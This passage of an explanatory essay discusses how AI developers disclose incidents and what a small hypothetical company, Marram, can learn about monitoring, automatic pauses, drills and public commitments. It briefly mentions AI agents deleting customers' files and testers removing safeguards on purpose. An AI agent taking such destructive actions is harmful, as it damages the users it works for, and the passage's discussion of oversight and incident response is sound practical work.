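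Counting disclosed incidents would therefore be a bad way to compare companies. Anthropic discloses more than it has to, so it would look worse than a developer that publishes nothing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) praised the company for revealing a lot of alarming information it could have withheld. He was moderately reassured, but only on the assumption that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Readers cannot test that assumption from the report alone. Outside investigations such as METR's help, but they also depend on what the company lets the investigators see.

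The record is even thinner for small developers. Reporters follow OpenAI every day, but few would hear about an agent that deleted files belonging to three of Marram's customers. Unless one of those customers was well known or went to court, the incident would probably never become public. The scarcity of published incidents at small companies therefore does not show that they are safe, and it leaves them little to learn from except the experience of much larger firms.

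### What a company of eight can take from this

Some of that experience applies to small companies too, because each response depended on something a company of any size can have: a good copy, a way to switch something off, or a working contact address. OpenAI had an earlier model to return to, and Lemkin had a working backup. DeepSeek could close its database within an hour once somebody reached it.

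Much of the rest depends on staff. OpenAI's 30-minute rule requires someone to be available at all hours. In the earlier example, a monitor at Marram raised four false alarms a day. If they came evenly around the clock, about 21 of the 28 each week would fall outside office hours, and an engineer who had to judge each one within half an hour would hardly sleep. Thirty minutes is also too long to wait when the harm could be serious. Marram assumed that its agent could do $36,000 of damage in that time. Marram's automatic pause, which leaves the customer to decide whether a task continues, suits the company better.

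Large developers can also pause for longer. Anthropic had other work to do when it stopped outside testing, but Marram sells only one product and would have to fall back on its reduced service.

The incidents may differ as well. Most of those at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 involved very capable models and testers who had removed safeguards on purpose. Marram's agent is weaker, and its most likely serious failure is a bad update that deletes customers' files. Replit's weekend is more relevant to that than the break-in at Hugging Face. But Marram fine-tunes open-weight models, which are some months behind the best models, so small developers could fairly soon have the problems that large ones had in the summer of 2026.

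Small developers might get earlier warning from the larger ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has an agreement for sharing information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear how companies use the agreement. According to Anthropic, the forum announced plans in 2026 to include more organisations outside its membership. If these organisations include start-ups, Marram could learn about a problem before it reached the news.

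Marram could also make a better promise than the large companies have made. "We will run exercises" commits a company to very little, because an outsider can't tell when it has broken the promise. Marram might write on its website:

> We hold two tabletop exercises and four live drills a year. Each January we publish their dates, the longest delay we found, and whether we have fixed its cause.

Customers could check that in a minute. A competitor will probably quote the delay, which may worry the founders. They can limit the risk by publishing a fault only after repairing it, but they would also need to state how many repairs are still open, or Marram's record would become as selective as everyone else's.
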